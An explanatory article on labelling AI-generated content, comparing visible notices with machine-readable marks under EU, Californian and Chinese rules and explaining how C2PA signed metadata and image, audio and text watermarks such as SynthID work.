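# Labelling AI-generated content for people and for machines

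## What are the two layers, and who is each one for?

Generative AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators, produce text, pictures, sound and video that people often cannot tell apart from human work. Two kinds of signal can accompany this content. A *notice* is a label, icon, caption or spoken disclaimer that tells people that AI made or altered what they are seeing or hearing. A *mark* is a machine-readable sign of the same fact, placed either in the file's metadata (information stored beside the content) or inside the content itself, where software can find it but people do not perceive it. The notices make up the human layer, and the marks make up the machine layer.

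Governments now regulate both layers. China's mandatory technical standard took effect on 1 September 2025. California's AI Transparency Act and the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. The EU gave generative systems extra time, which the law firm Akin describes in *Guidelines on Transparency Obligations Under the EU AI Act* (2026), but that period ended on 2 December.

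The distinction is older than these rules. *In Transparency We Trust* (Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh, 2024), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, sorted disclosure methods into human-facing and machine-readable ones and rated how well each could limit the harms of undisclosed AI content. It rated human-facing notices "low", because they depend on whether the recipient sees them and cares, and machine-readable marks "fair", provided that good software exists to read them. The ratings were the researchers' judgement rather than experimental results, but notices and marks still depend on these conditions.

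### One picture, from generator to viewer

Suppose an editor at a regional news site in the EU is illustrating an article about flood defences and asks an image generator for a photorealistic picture of the town's old bridge under water. The bridge exists, but the flood never happened.

The company behind the image generator is the *provider*, meaning whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market. It is in the best position of anyone in the chain to label the picture, because it knows for certain that AI made it. It can write a signed statement of origin into the file's metadata, hide a watermark in the pixels and keep a compact description of the picture in a database. It can also offer the editor a button that adds a visible label to the picture. Once the editor downloads the file, the provider controls only the database.

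The news site is the *deployer*, which means whoever uses an AI system professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) tie this role to responsibility for deciding whether and how to use AI. The editor is therefore not a separate deployer, because they act on the site's instructions. A company that commissions an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether to use AI is not a deployer either. The site has to add a notice because the picture shows a real place and would falsely appear authentic, which makes it a deep fake under the AI Act. The notice can be an icon in the corner of the picture or a caption underneath. The site can also remove the picture's metadata by accident, since some software may drop it when the editor crops the picture and saves a smaller version.

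A reader then posts the picture to a social network, which is a *platform*, a service that distributes content others upload. Search engines count as platforms too. The caption stays on the news site, but an icon inside the picture travels with it unless someone crops it out. The platform re-encodes the upload, writing the picture into a new file, often with stronger compression, and this may remove any metadata that is still there. Before re-encoding, the platform could read the metadata and show its own notice next to the post. EU law does not treat a platform as a deployer when it merely passes on other people's content. The Commission "strongly encourages" such services to preserve marks and notices, but the AI Act does not oblige them to.

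The last person is the viewer, who scrolls past the picture of the bridge in a second or two and perceives only notices. A viewer with doubts can save the picture and submit it to a *detector*, software that looks for a mark and reports whether it is there. The AI Act requires information to reach people by the time of their "first exposure". For marks, the European Commission takes this to be the moment when someone wants to check a piece of content and opens the detector. This is a generous reading of "first", and it implies that the machine layer alone reaches only people who already suspect something.

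The AI Act's duties for deployers do not apply to purely personal, non-professional use, which the Commission says includes deep fakes that individuals spread on social media in a personal capacity. The provider must still mark the picture. The Guidelines give the example of a deep fake on a family Christmas card, which needs a mark but no notice. A large share of the AI pictures in a social feed may therefore have marks but no notices, and whether anyone learns of their origin depends on the platform reading the marks.

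### The forms a notice or a mark can take

A notice can be part of the content itself, such as words across the corner of an image, a caption in the opening frame of a video, or a spoken sentence at the start of a recording. China's standard, as translated into English in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, requires the text on an image to be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side in height, and the text on a video to stay up for at least two seconds.

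A notice can also appear in the interface around the content, as a line under a post or a banner across a chat window. This kind of notice is easy to add and correct, and it does not spoil the picture, but it is lost as soon as the content leaves the page. For that reason, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code of June 2026 for companies that want a recognised way to comply, asks deployers to embed the notice in the content or use an overlay that looks embedded.

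Marks come in two main forms. *Signed metadata* is information stored beside the content in a file and sealed with a cryptographic signature, so that later changes can be detected. A *watermark* is an imperceptible signal built into the pixels, the sound or the choice of words, which a matching detector can find. Signed metadata can hold a good deal of detail, such as the name of the system and the time of creation, but it requires a file. *Free-form text*, such as a chat message or a copied paragraph, has no file around it, so only a watermark can mark it. The Code does not require a watermark on text below about 200 tokens (word fragments, so roughly 150 English words), because current techniques are too unreliable at that length. A short AI-written comment under a news story can therefore comply without any mark.

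A *fingerprint* adds nothing to the content. The provider stores a compact description of each output in a database and can later recognise copies, even altered ones. For text, it may also keep a log of the exact wording. Strictly, neither is a mark. Nobody can strip them from a file, because they were never in it. But only someone with access to the database can check them, and a log of everything a system has written is itself a privacy problem. The Code treats both as optional extras that are not enough on their own.

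When content carries no mark, some software tries to guess from its features whether AI made it, which is called *forensic detection*. The Code's drafters did not consider this method mature enough to meet the AI Act's requirements. Its most worrying error is the *false positive*, which wrongly identifies content as AI-generated and can discredit an honest photographer or student.

### Who needs to know what

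The bridge picture has already passed through four sets of hands, and others will want to know about it for their own reasons.

| Audience | What they need to know | Form that can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer | Whether AI made or altered this, at a glance | Notice in the content or in the interface around it |
| Blind or deaf viewer | The same, through a sense they can use | Blind: spoken notice, or text that a screen reader can voice. Deaf: visible notice, or a vibration before audio-only content |
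| Publisher | Whether incoming material is AI-made, and so whether to add a notice | Signed metadata, with a watermark detector as backup |
| Platform | The origin of a huge number of uploads, without human inspection | Signed metadata, and watermarks where it can run the matching detectors |
| Fact-checker | Which system made an item, often from a damaged copy, and on what evidence | Watermark, fingerprint or log; signed metadata if the original file turns up |
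| Regulator | Whether the provider marked the content and the deployer gave notice | Both layers, plus the provider's detector |
| Search engine | The origin of an item it lists, so that it can tell the searcher | Signed metadata, if the source page kept it |
| Developer collecting training data | Which items are AI-made, in bulk | Signed metadata or watermark; for copied text, only a watermark or a log |

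In the second row, the division between people and machines is less clear, because software has to read a notice before a blind viewer can receive it. A screen reader, the software that voices a page for blind users, can't convey an icon that exists only as pixels. The Code therefore calls for deployers to provide icons that assistive technology can detect, audio descriptions, and tactile cues such as a vibration before a fake recording plays.

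Under the Code, fact-checkers, regulators, law enforcement, the media, researchers and civil society groups get the best terms for using detectors. Providers who sign the Code must give them access free of charge and without limits on volume. The result must show, as far as technically feasible, whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. Users can download it in signed form with a timestamp and a hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if the file does. A fact-checker can therefore show others exactly which file the detector examined. Providers may reserve watermark detectors for free-form text for verified experts, because these detectors make more mistakes.

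Detectors are free for everyone in principle, but a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge anyone who sends very many requests, except those on the list of users with unlimited free access. Platforms and search engines are not on that list, so a platform that wants to check every upload may have to pay. This is one reason why signed metadata, which anyone can read using an open standard, suits platforms better than watermarks do, even though it is easier to lose.

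Developers of AI models are a less obvious audience. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh describe model collapse, in which a model's output gets worse because its training data contain too much material from earlier models, and suggest that it partly explains why AI companies volunteered to watermark their output. The motive is plausible, but a watermark mainly helps a company recognise its own output. The company learns little about other companies' output without access to their detectors. Notices are of little use to developers, because a program that collects millions of pictures may well drop the captions.

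### Three vocabularies for the same split

The laws divide the field in roughly the same place but use different words.

| | China | California (2024 act) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Explicit label | Manifest disclosure | Labelling |
| Mark | Implicit label | Latent disclosure | Marking |
| Basis of the split | Whether users perceive it | Whether a person easily perceives, understands or recognises it | Who acts: deployers label, providers mark |

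In a Chinese document, "label" can mean a label that isn't visible to people. The standard requires this implicit label to be in the metadata, and watermarks are optional. The metadata identifies the service that generated the content and the platform that distributed it. It also includes a code for the claim of AI origin: 1 if the content is AI-made, 2 if it may be, and 3 if it is suspected to be. None of the European or Californian terms includes such a scale.

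China's standard requires a label that people can perceive, which doesn't guarantee that they will understand it. For example, a provider can mark the start of a recording with the rhythm short-long-short-short, Morse code for "AI". Everyone with normal hearing can hear it, but few listeners will know what it means. The EU's Code also allows a sound signal in place of words, but only together with public information or repeated explanations of what the signal means.

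California law may no longer define "manifest" and "latent" disclosures. The June 2026 text of an amending bill deleted both definitions, along with the duty to offer users a visible disclosure, according to *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill became law on 30 September 2026 with immediate effect, according to *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

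The European Code calls for a "multi-layered marking approach" with "at least two layers of machine-readable marking". These layers are signed metadata and a watermark, which serves as a backup if the metadata is lost. Neither is a visible notice, so a provider can meet this demand in full and the viewer will still see nothing. Confusingly, the Code also uses "second layer" for the details that may open when a viewer taps the icon.

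### Origin is not truth

A notice and a mark both give information about where content came from, not whether it is true. The European Commission's Code states that the notice informs people that AI generated the content or had a role in changing it, and does not aim to inform them about the content's trustworthiness.

Whether a picture is AI-made is a separate question from whether it misleads people. If the bridge picture is captioned "how the bridge would look at the flood level engineers expect by 2050", it is AI-made but may fairly illustrate a sound estimate. If someone posts a real photograph of a flood in another country as this morning's news from the town, the post is false, but the photograph should carry no notice or mark of AI origin.

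Official language sometimes blurs the difference. The synopsis of the Californian committee's analysis describes the state's plan as labelling all generative AI content "fake" and a significant portion of real content "real". This shorthand is understandable, but it invites the inference that worried the bill's author, Senator Becker. He warns in the same analysis that visible labels imply that "unlabeled content is authentic and labeled content is suspect", whether or not that is true.

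Both inferences are unsafe. A picture may lack a notice because a private person made it, and lack a mark because its generator never added one or a screenshot removed it. A detector usually recognises only one marking technique, so a negative result from one company's detector is no evidence about the output of another company's system. The presence of a notice or mark also needs careful interpretation, because AI involvement comes in degrees. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh place content on a spectrum that runs from an untouched photograph through contrast adjustment and face replacement to a wholly synthetic scene. The EU's icons divide that spectrum into "generated" and "modified", and a viewer who sees "modified" still does not know whether AI removed a lamp post or added the flood.

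## How does signed metadata say where a file came from?

Metadata can describe what AI changed in a file, where and with which tool, because the record sits beside the content and has room for detail. The open standard for such records is Content Credentials, maintained by an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The group reported more than 500 members in *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026). According to an OpenAI help page, camera makers and news organisations also use the standard to certify ordinary photographs, so a file with Content Credentials is not necessarily AI-made.

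C2PA (2026) described how signed metadata works in version 2.3 of its technical specification, dated 5 January. Version 2.4 added a statement with details of the AI model. C2PA's 30 July guide, *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), shows developers how to apply the standard to AI output.

### What the record contains

A Content Credential, or *record* for short, consists of statements about one file, a list of those statements and a signature. C2PA calls the record a "manifest" and each statement an "assertion".

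For AI content, the statement about actions is the most important. It starts with either "created", for something new, or "opened", for work on an existing file. An action can include the time, the software and a *digital source type*, which is a value from a vocabulary maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. The value `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` means that a model generated the whole file without existing media as its main input. `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` covers an existing work that someone corrected or extended with generative AI, and `compositeSynthetic` covers a montage with at least one AI-made element. A person's own changes get the value `humanEdits`.

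These values are nearly as coarse as the EU's "generated" and "modified" icons. An optional "region of interest" attached to an action adds detail. In C2PA's guide, one example gives the pixel coordinates of a rectangle from which AI removed a tree, and another marks seconds 32.5 to 47 of a video, where AI replaced a speaker's face. Display software can outline the region on the picture. Some editing tools do not track regions, and a record without them is still valid.

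The AI-disclosure statement in version 2.4 has one compulsory field, the type of model. A developer may add the model's name and the degree of human oversight, for example "prompt_guided".

The signer of a record may vouch for only part of it. The specification separates "created" statements, which count as the signer's own, from "gathered" ones, which the signer only passes on, such as information that a user typed in. Even the signer's own statements may be false. Under C2PA's guiding principles, the standard checks only that statements belong to the file, have the correct form and are free from tampering. A camera that signs its photographs would also sign a photograph of a computer screen showing the flooded bridge, and the record would correctly give a camera as the source.

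### From the picture to the signature

When an image generator saves a JPEG, its software builds the record in four steps.

1. It computes a hash of the file and stores it in a statement. The calculation skips the part of the file that will hold the record, since a record cannot contain a hash of itself.
2. It hashes every statement, including the one with the file's hash, and lists the results in a *claim*, along with its own name.
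3. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which a certification authority confirms that the public key belongs to a particular organisation or product. It should also obtain a time-stamp from an independent service.

C2PA calls the first step "hard binding", because the hash fits only this exact file and not even a resized copy of it.

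Each step protects the one before it. If someone changes the source type from `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` to `humanEdits`, the hash of that statement no longer matches the one in the claim. If they also update the hash in the claim, the signature fails, and they cannot make a new one without the provider's private key. They could delete the whole record without any key, or write a new one and sign it with their own key, but then the certificate would be theirs too.

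Anyone can generate a pair of keys and issue a certificate under any name, so the checking software must be told which certificates to accept. As part of its conformance programme, C2PA keeps a trust list of certification authorities, and a white paper by C2PA (2025) describes a similar list for time-stamping services. OpenAI's image generator now has conforming status under that programme, which gives platforms a trusted way to read the generator's records, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

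A signed record stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires, unless it has a time-stamp, which lets the checker use the time of signing instead. C2PA expects time-stamped records to remain checkable indefinitely. This may be optimistic, because the specification permits only signature methods based on RSA or elliptic curves, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. C2PA will have to replace these methods at some point.

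### What a checker reports

C2PA's guide includes a sample record for a picture from a fictional generator, Fabrikam Text2Image. If that generator had made the bridge picture, the record would look roughly like this.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | "Created" on 15 March 2026 at 14:30 UTC |
| Software | Fabrikam Text2Image, version 3.5 |
| Digital source type | `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` |
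| Hard binding | Hashes of the segments that make up the JPEG |
| Claim | A hash of each statement, and the name of the software that wrote the record |
| Signature | The signed claim, with the provider's certificate and a time-stamp |

A checker, which C2PA calls a validator, finds the record inside the JPEG and recomputes the hash of each statement. It verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate and traces the certificate back to an authority on its trust list. It also looks for evidence that the issuer has revoked the certificate. It then hashes the picture and compares the result with the stored value. If every check passes, the record is "Trusted", and the checker can report that Fabrikam's software generated the picture on 15 March.

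If someone lightens one pixel and saves the file with a program that copies the old record unchanged, the signature still verifies because the claim is the same. But the picture's hash no longer matches the one in the record, so the checker reports `assertion.boxesHash.mismatch`, the code for a JPEG hashed by segment. The checker cannot determine whether someone edited the picture or attached a record from another file, or how much of the picture changed if it was edited.

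The specification advises software not to display data from a file that fails this check, or else to add a warning and not attribute the data to the signer. This makes sense for a press photograph, because a forger could otherwise use the record to make a fake look authentic. But with AI content, it helps someone who wants to pass off the flooded bridge as real, since altering one pixel may be enough to hide the record. If a broken record names an image generator, a platform would do better to treat that as a reason to look for a watermark.

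If someone deletes the record, the checker can look for a copy in several other places. The web server may send the address of a separate copy along with the picture, the remaining metadata may contain a link, or a file with the same name and the ending `.c2pa` may sit in the same folder. If all of these fail, the checker has nothing to validate and cannot tell the picture from a photograph that never had a record. OpenAI's public checking tool gives no firm result in this case.

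When a checker does not recognise a record's signer, it reports the code `signingCredential.untrusted`. The specification is unclear about whether such a record can be "Valid". It defines a "Trusted" record as a Valid one with a recognised signer, which implies that a record from an unrecognised signer can still be Valid. But a Valid record needs a verified signature, and the validation procedure rejects an unrecognised signer's claim before verifying the signature. One checker may therefore show such a record with a caveat while another withholds it.

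The result also depends on the checker's settings, because users may add other authorities or individual certificates that they trust. A newspaper that signs with a certificate from outside C2PA's list could be a known signer on its staff's computers but unknown elsewhere.

### When someone edits the file

When the editor at the news site crops the bridge picture, its hash changes. If the editing program supports C2PA, it writes a new record for the cropped version and copies the old record into the file beside it. The new record lists an "opened" action first, then the crop. The "opened" action refers to the earlier version as the parent and includes a hash of the parent's record. The record for a montage is similar, but it lists each added picture as a component.

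After a picture is cropped, the file no longer contains the uncropped version, so a later checker can compare hashes only for the newest record. It can still verify the old record's signature, but it has to rely on the editing program to confirm that the old record matched the old picture. The program must check the earlier version when opening it and store the result.

A platform may need to read a file's older records as well as its newest one to label AI content correctly. In C2PA's example of a person editing an AI-made file, the newest record contains only "opened" and an edit with the source type `humanEdits`. The AI origin appears in the parent's record. A platform that reads only the newest record would correctly identify the human edits but miss that a model made the picture.

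The recorded history can also start after the picture was generated. If the bridge picture loses its record before the editor opens it, the editing program can describe the parent only as a file of unknown provenance. The program may declare the parent AI-made if it has grounds to, such as having called the generator itself. Otherwise the cropped picture can have a fully trusted record that doesn't mention AI.

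### Formats that anyone can write

Several simpler formats declare AI origin without a signature. The oldest one related to C2PA's source type is the IPTC's photo metadata, which uses the same vocabulary in an ordinary text field. CEPIC, the picture agencies' association, recommends in *The transparency obligations of the AI Act take effect* that its members keep using these fields, and it asks their customers not to strip them. The European Code calls for signed metadata, so the field alone would not be enough for a provider that follows the Code.

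China's mandatory standard puts its implicit label in a metadata field named "AIGC", for AI-generated content. The standard reserves space where companies may store data to protect the field's integrity, but it does not require a signature.

For web pages, a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) is discussing a syntax for labelling text on a scale from entirely human-written to produced by a system without human oversight. The aim, according to W3C's *AI Content Disclosure*, is to help authors and services comply with the AI Act. The proposal that Search Engine Journal describes would add an attribute to a section's HTML, so that a human-written article and an AI-generated summary on the same page could each be marked correctly. Earlier ideas covered only a whole page or a whole server response. The group still had to agree on its scope at its first public meeting on 11 May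 2026, according to W3C's *AI Content Disclosure CG Kickoff Call*, and community groups do not speak for W3C.

| Format | Where it sits | What it can hold | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials | In the file or in a separate copy | Source type, tool, time, edits, regions, model, inputs | Required |
| IPTC source type | Photo metadata | One value for the kind of origin | None |
| Chinese AIGC field | File metadata | Certainty of AI origin, generating service, platform | Not required |
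| Draft HTML attribute | Code of a web page | Degree of AI involvement in a section | None |

Anyone with a metadata editor can write or change the unsigned fields, and whoever controls a web page controls its attributes. Both give honest publishers an easy way to pass information along, but they are weak evidence in a dispute. Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph can write `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` into its IPTC field, and nothing in the file would show who did it. A signature guards against this kind of forgery but does not make a mark harder to delete.

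The hash in a C2PA record can also cover other metadata in the same file, such as an IPTC field, so that any later change to the field is detectable. The signer vouches for the field's content only if the signer's own statements repeat it.

Version 2.3 also extended Content Credentials to plain text. The software writes the record into the text as a run of invisible Unicode characters. The record can travel with a copied passage, but any program that filters out such characters deletes it. The hash also covers the exact wording, so changing a word or copying only one paragraph breaks the match. A watermark in the choice of words tolerates more editing and excerpting.

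### Finding a lost record

The specification allows a provider to make a lost record recoverable through *soft binding*. Before releasing the picture, the provider stores a copy of the record in a searchable database. It then either embeds an invisible watermark that refers to the copy or computes a fingerprint of the picture and stores it with the record. If the picture turns up without metadata, a checker can retrieve the record by reading the watermark, or by recomputing the fingerprint and searching for the closest match. C2PA calls a record with such a backup a Durable Content Credential.

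A watermark can act as a pointer to a stored copy of a file's metadata. OpenAI presents the watermark in its images only as a signal of AI origin that can survive when the metadata does not. Its detector can report that an OpenAI tool probably processed a picture. With a pointer, a checker could also retrieve the date, the software and the edits.

The recovered record is weaker evidence than one that arrived with the file. The copy in circulation has usually been re-encoded, so its hash will not match, and C2PA forbids using a soft binding in place of a hard one. The record suggests that the picture derives from one that Fabrikam's software made, but it cannot show that nobody has altered the picture since. Fingerprints are not unique, so a search may return the record of a similar picture. Recovery also works only if someone keeps the database running and the checker supports the particular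 watermark or fingerprint method.

### What the details reveal

A C2PA record can include the version of the tool, the time to the second, the region that AI changed and the model's settings. It can also include the text prompt, reference images and random seed, which C2PA calls the generation recipe. Finding OpenAI's watermark, by contrast, does not show how much of a picture its tools generated, whether they only edited a user's upload, or who was responsible.

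Including the prompt in a file's metadata is useful to fact-checkers but risky for the person who wrote it. If an editor's prompt named a source at the water authority, that name could travel with the published picture. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information and advises developers to get the writer's consent before embedding them. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* defines a separate, optional signed statement that ties a person or organisation to a file and that the signer cannot easily disown later. Providers can leave all of this out, and OpenAI states that its signals contain no details of the user, organisation or prompt.

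Signed metadata can reveal what an editor cropped out of a photograph. Records can contain thumbnails, and the old record normally stays in the edited file, so a small picture of a cropped-out bystander may remain in the metadata.

C2PA allows *redaction*, the removal of a statement from an earlier version's record. This can happen only when someone creates a new version of the file, because a record cannot redact its own statements. The new record must list what kind of statement was removed. Nobody may redact the list of actions, because it is essential to the file's history. Redaction does not change copies of the earlier version already in circulation.

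Checking a file can also compromise the checker's privacy. A checker may query the issuer's server to see whether a certificate has been revoked, and the specification warns that this can reveal to an observer which file someone is examining. The query is therefore optional, and the signer's software can instead store a recent answer from the server in the record.

Soft binding makes the privacy problem harder because it restores metadata regardless of why it was lost. A photographer who deletes the metadata to protect someone may not realise that a watermark still points to a complete copy in a database. A provider that offers recovery should therefore store only what it is willing to attach to every copy of the picture.

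## How does a watermark put a mark inside an image, a sound or a text?

A watermark consists of many small changes or choices spread through the content. No single one proves anything, but a detector can add them up if it has the key, a secret number that the provider used to make the mark.

### Hiding a pattern in a picture

Software can easily find a mark that people miss. Suppose the generator that made the flooded bridge uses its key to give each of the picture's million pixels a plus or a minus. It makes every plus pixel one step brighter, on the usual scale of 256 steps, and every minus pixel one step darker, a change nobody would notice. The detector works out the same pluses and minuses from the key, adds up the brightness of the plus pixels and subtracts that of the minus pixels. In an unmarked picture, the two sums roughly cancel. If the picture's own detail varies at random by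 about ten steps per pixel, the difference left over by chance has a standard deviation, or typical size, of 10 × √1,000,000 = 10,000 steps. The mark adds 1,000,000 steps to the difference, which is 100 standard deviations.

This is far more than a detector needs, so the provider can also make the watermark carry a message. For a message of 100 bits (ones and zeros), it splits the pixels into 100 groups of 10,000 and uses each group for one bit. It adds the pattern to the group if the bit is a one, and the reversed pattern if the bit is a zero. Each bit then stands out by 10 standard deviations, so the detector can still read it reliably. With 10,000 bits, each group has only 100 pixels, the signal is no larger than the chance variation, and the detector misreads about one bit in six. The provider could fix this by changing each pixel by ten steps, but then the sky would look speckled.

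In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe the same three-way trade-off between quality, robustness and payload (the message the mark carries) for Google DeepMind's image watermark. They point out that a strong mark with a large payload would be trivial to make if it could be visible.

SynthID-Image replaces the fixed pattern with two trained neural networks. An encoder makes a slightly altered copy of a finished picture, and a decoder checks a picture for the mark. Developers usually train such a pair together, damaging the pictures between encoding and decoding, for example by compressing them. They penalise both networks for misread messages and the encoder for visible changes, so the encoder can learn to put more of the signal into choppy floodwater, where it is hard to see, than into a smooth sky. The decoder receives only the circulating picture, not the original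 or the prompt.

By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames in this way. Gowal and colleagues found automated measures of picture quality unreliable, so they relied mainly on people judging difficult examples. They wanted the encoder to add less than 10% to the time it takes to generate a picture. The decoder also has to be fast, because it may eventually run on most of the pictures people share online.

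Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID with other methods, setting every detector to a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners had the best picture quality and missed the fewest marks. Even at that rate, a large platform would wrongly flag 1,000 of every million unmarked photographs it checked.

A payload can point to a stored metadata record, as in soft binding. Google uses its payload to serve different generators, users and settings. OpenAI adopted SynthID for its images in May 2026, and its checking tool looks specifically for SynthID marks from OpenAI. Something in the mark, such as the payload or the key, must therefore distinguish OpenAI's images from Google's.

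### Video and sound

A video is a series of pictures, so an encoder can mark its frames one by one, and the detector can combine evidence from many frames. For sound, an encoder can convert the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. It then alters the chart slightly and converts it back into sound.

OpenAI has put SynthID marks into audio from ChatGPT and its programming interface (API) since 31 July 2026. According to OpenAI, detection generally works best on clips of 10 to 60 seconds, and a clip that is too short may show no mark. A short clip has less room for evidence of the mark, as does a picture with few pixels.

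### During generation or afterwards

SynthID-Image marks a picture after the generator has finished. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that work during generation. Both are for diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. Tree-Ring places a pattern in the starting noise. The detector finds the pattern by running the process backwards from the finished picture, which requires the generating model. Stable Signature retrains the part of the generator that produces the final pixels so that every picture contains the same string of bits.

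Adding a watermark after generation works with any generator and cannot make its output less varied. But it always alters the finished picture, which may reduce its quality. Some methods that add the watermark during generation provably cause no loss of quality, but Gowal and colleagues note that they can reduce variety.

Marking during generation has a practical advantage for models that anyone can download, because a user who runs the model at home could skip a separate marking step. With Stable Signature, the model's parameters produce the mark, and Dao and colleagues note that users cannot easily disable it. Google has less need for this protection because it runs its image generators on its own servers.

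### Favouring half the vocabulary

A language model writes text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random. Text has nothing like brightness to adjust, so text watermarks influence this draw instead.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a simple way to watermark text. Before the model draws each token, the software uses the key and the preceding token to pick a random set of tokens, for example half the vocabulary, and makes them somewhat more likely.

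Suppose the news site asks a chatbot to continue the sentence "The river rose". The model gives "overnight" a probability of 40%, "quickly" 30%, "sharply" 20% and "again" 10%. The favoured half contains "quickly" and "again". If the software triples the weight of these two words and rescales everything to 100%, their combined probability rises from 40% to 67%. After a different word, the software picks a different half, so "quickly" does not become more common everywhere.

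The detector uses the key to work out the favoured half at each position and counts how many of the words belong to it. It does not need the language model. Unmarked text of *n* words contains *n*/2 favoured words on average, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. For 200 words, that is 100 with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the detector finds 130, the excess is 30/7.1 = 4.2 standard deviations, which would happen by chance about once in 70,000 unmarked passages.

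The table shows the same share of favoured words, 65%, at three lengths. For simplicity, it treats each word as one token.

| Words | Favoured by chance | Standard deviation | Favoured words found | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 2.2 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 100 | 7.1 | 130 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 15.8 | 650 | 9.5 |

About 13% of unmarked 20-word passages would contain 13 or more favoured words, so the result in the first row is weak evidence of a watermark. The excess grows with the square root of the passage's length, so doubling the excess takes four times as many words.

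The calculation assumes that the key has no systematic connection with the way people write. This is true on average over all possible keys, but a provider uses one key for a very large amount of text. If a key happens to favour many common word pairs, such as frequent words after "the", the detector will flag human writing too often.

Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 random keys on 10,000 unmarked passages from each of several collections, with the detector set to a false-positive rate of 1%. For the favoured-words method, the average false-positive rate across keys stayed below 1%. But about one key in ten had a rate above 1.5% on ordinary web text, and 14.7% of keys did on the worst collection.

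They recommend a much stricter threshold, which gives an average false-positive rate of 0.0025% over all keys. At that average, no more than 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%, since otherwise those keys alone would push the average higher (0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025%). The chance of picking one of those keys plus the chance of a false positive with any other key is then at most 1%. In the simple test, this threshold is about 4.1 standard deviations, so the passage with 130 favoured words would only just pass. At 1,000 tokens, the stricter threshold reduces the share of marked passages the detector finds from 99.8% to 99.3%, and the reduction is larger for short passages.

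### A tournament between likely words

The method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues changes the model's probabilities, so marked text differs slightly from what the model would otherwise write. SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's text watermark, avoids this. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes its knockout tournament for each token. The software draws several candidates from the model's own probabilities, and scores computed from the key decide the winner.

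The paper's illustration has three rounds and eight candidates. Suppose the text so far is "After the storm the river was" and the model draws "high" three times, "swollen" twice, "brown" twice and "loud" once. The software uses the key and the four preceding tokens to compute a score of 0 or 1 for each word in each round.

| Word | Probability | Copies drawn | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
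| high | 40% | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| swollen | 30% | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| brown | 20% | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| loud | 10% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

1. In the first round, "high" meets another "high" and one of them goes through. "Swollen" beats "high". "Swollen" and "brown" tie, and a random choice sends "brown" through. The other "brown" beats "loud".
2. In the second round, "high" beats one "brown". "Swollen" and the other "brown" tie, and "swollen" goes through at random.
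3. In the final, "swollen" beats "high" by 1 to 0 and becomes the next word.

The winner's scores are 1, 0 and 1. The detector later recomputes them from the key and the same four preceding tokens, and averages the scores of all the tokens in the passage. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text somewhat more. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would require drawing more than a billion candidates per token, but a faster version avoids drawing them one by one.

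The tournament is *non-distorting*, meaning that, averaged over all the random scores, each word is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it. Suppose a word has a probability of 90% and two candidates meet in a single match. Both candidates are that word in 81% of matches. In another 18%, only one is, and it has an even chance of winning because the scores are random. The word therefore wins 81% + 9% = 90% of the time. With three candidates per match, it would win only 88.2% of the time, and rarer words would appear too often. SynthID-Text can also run in this *distorting* form, which gives a stronger mark but somewhat lowers the quality of the text.

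A watermark that does not distort the choice of any single token can still distort a whole answer. If the same four tokens occur twice, the scores for the next token are the same both times, which can push the text into repetitive loops. The software therefore leaves a token unmarked when the four tokens before it have already occurred in that answer. This prevents distortion within each answer, but different answers to the same question still become more alike than they would be without the mark.

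Google also has a trained detector, which can find more marks than the simple average. No formula gives its false-positive rate, so its users have to set the threshold with a sample of unmarked text. Dao and colleagues did this with web text, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%. None of their 1,000 keys had a problem on more web text of the same kind, but all of them did on Python code, where the average key flagged more than a third of the unmarked code. Dao and colleagues suspect that Google uses a detector of this kind but could not confirm it. Their result is a good reason not to rely on a trained detector for kinds of text missing from the sample used to set its threshold.

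### Does the mark make writing worse?

Dathathri and colleagues tested whether watermarking affected the quality of answers from Google's Gemini chatbot. They sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

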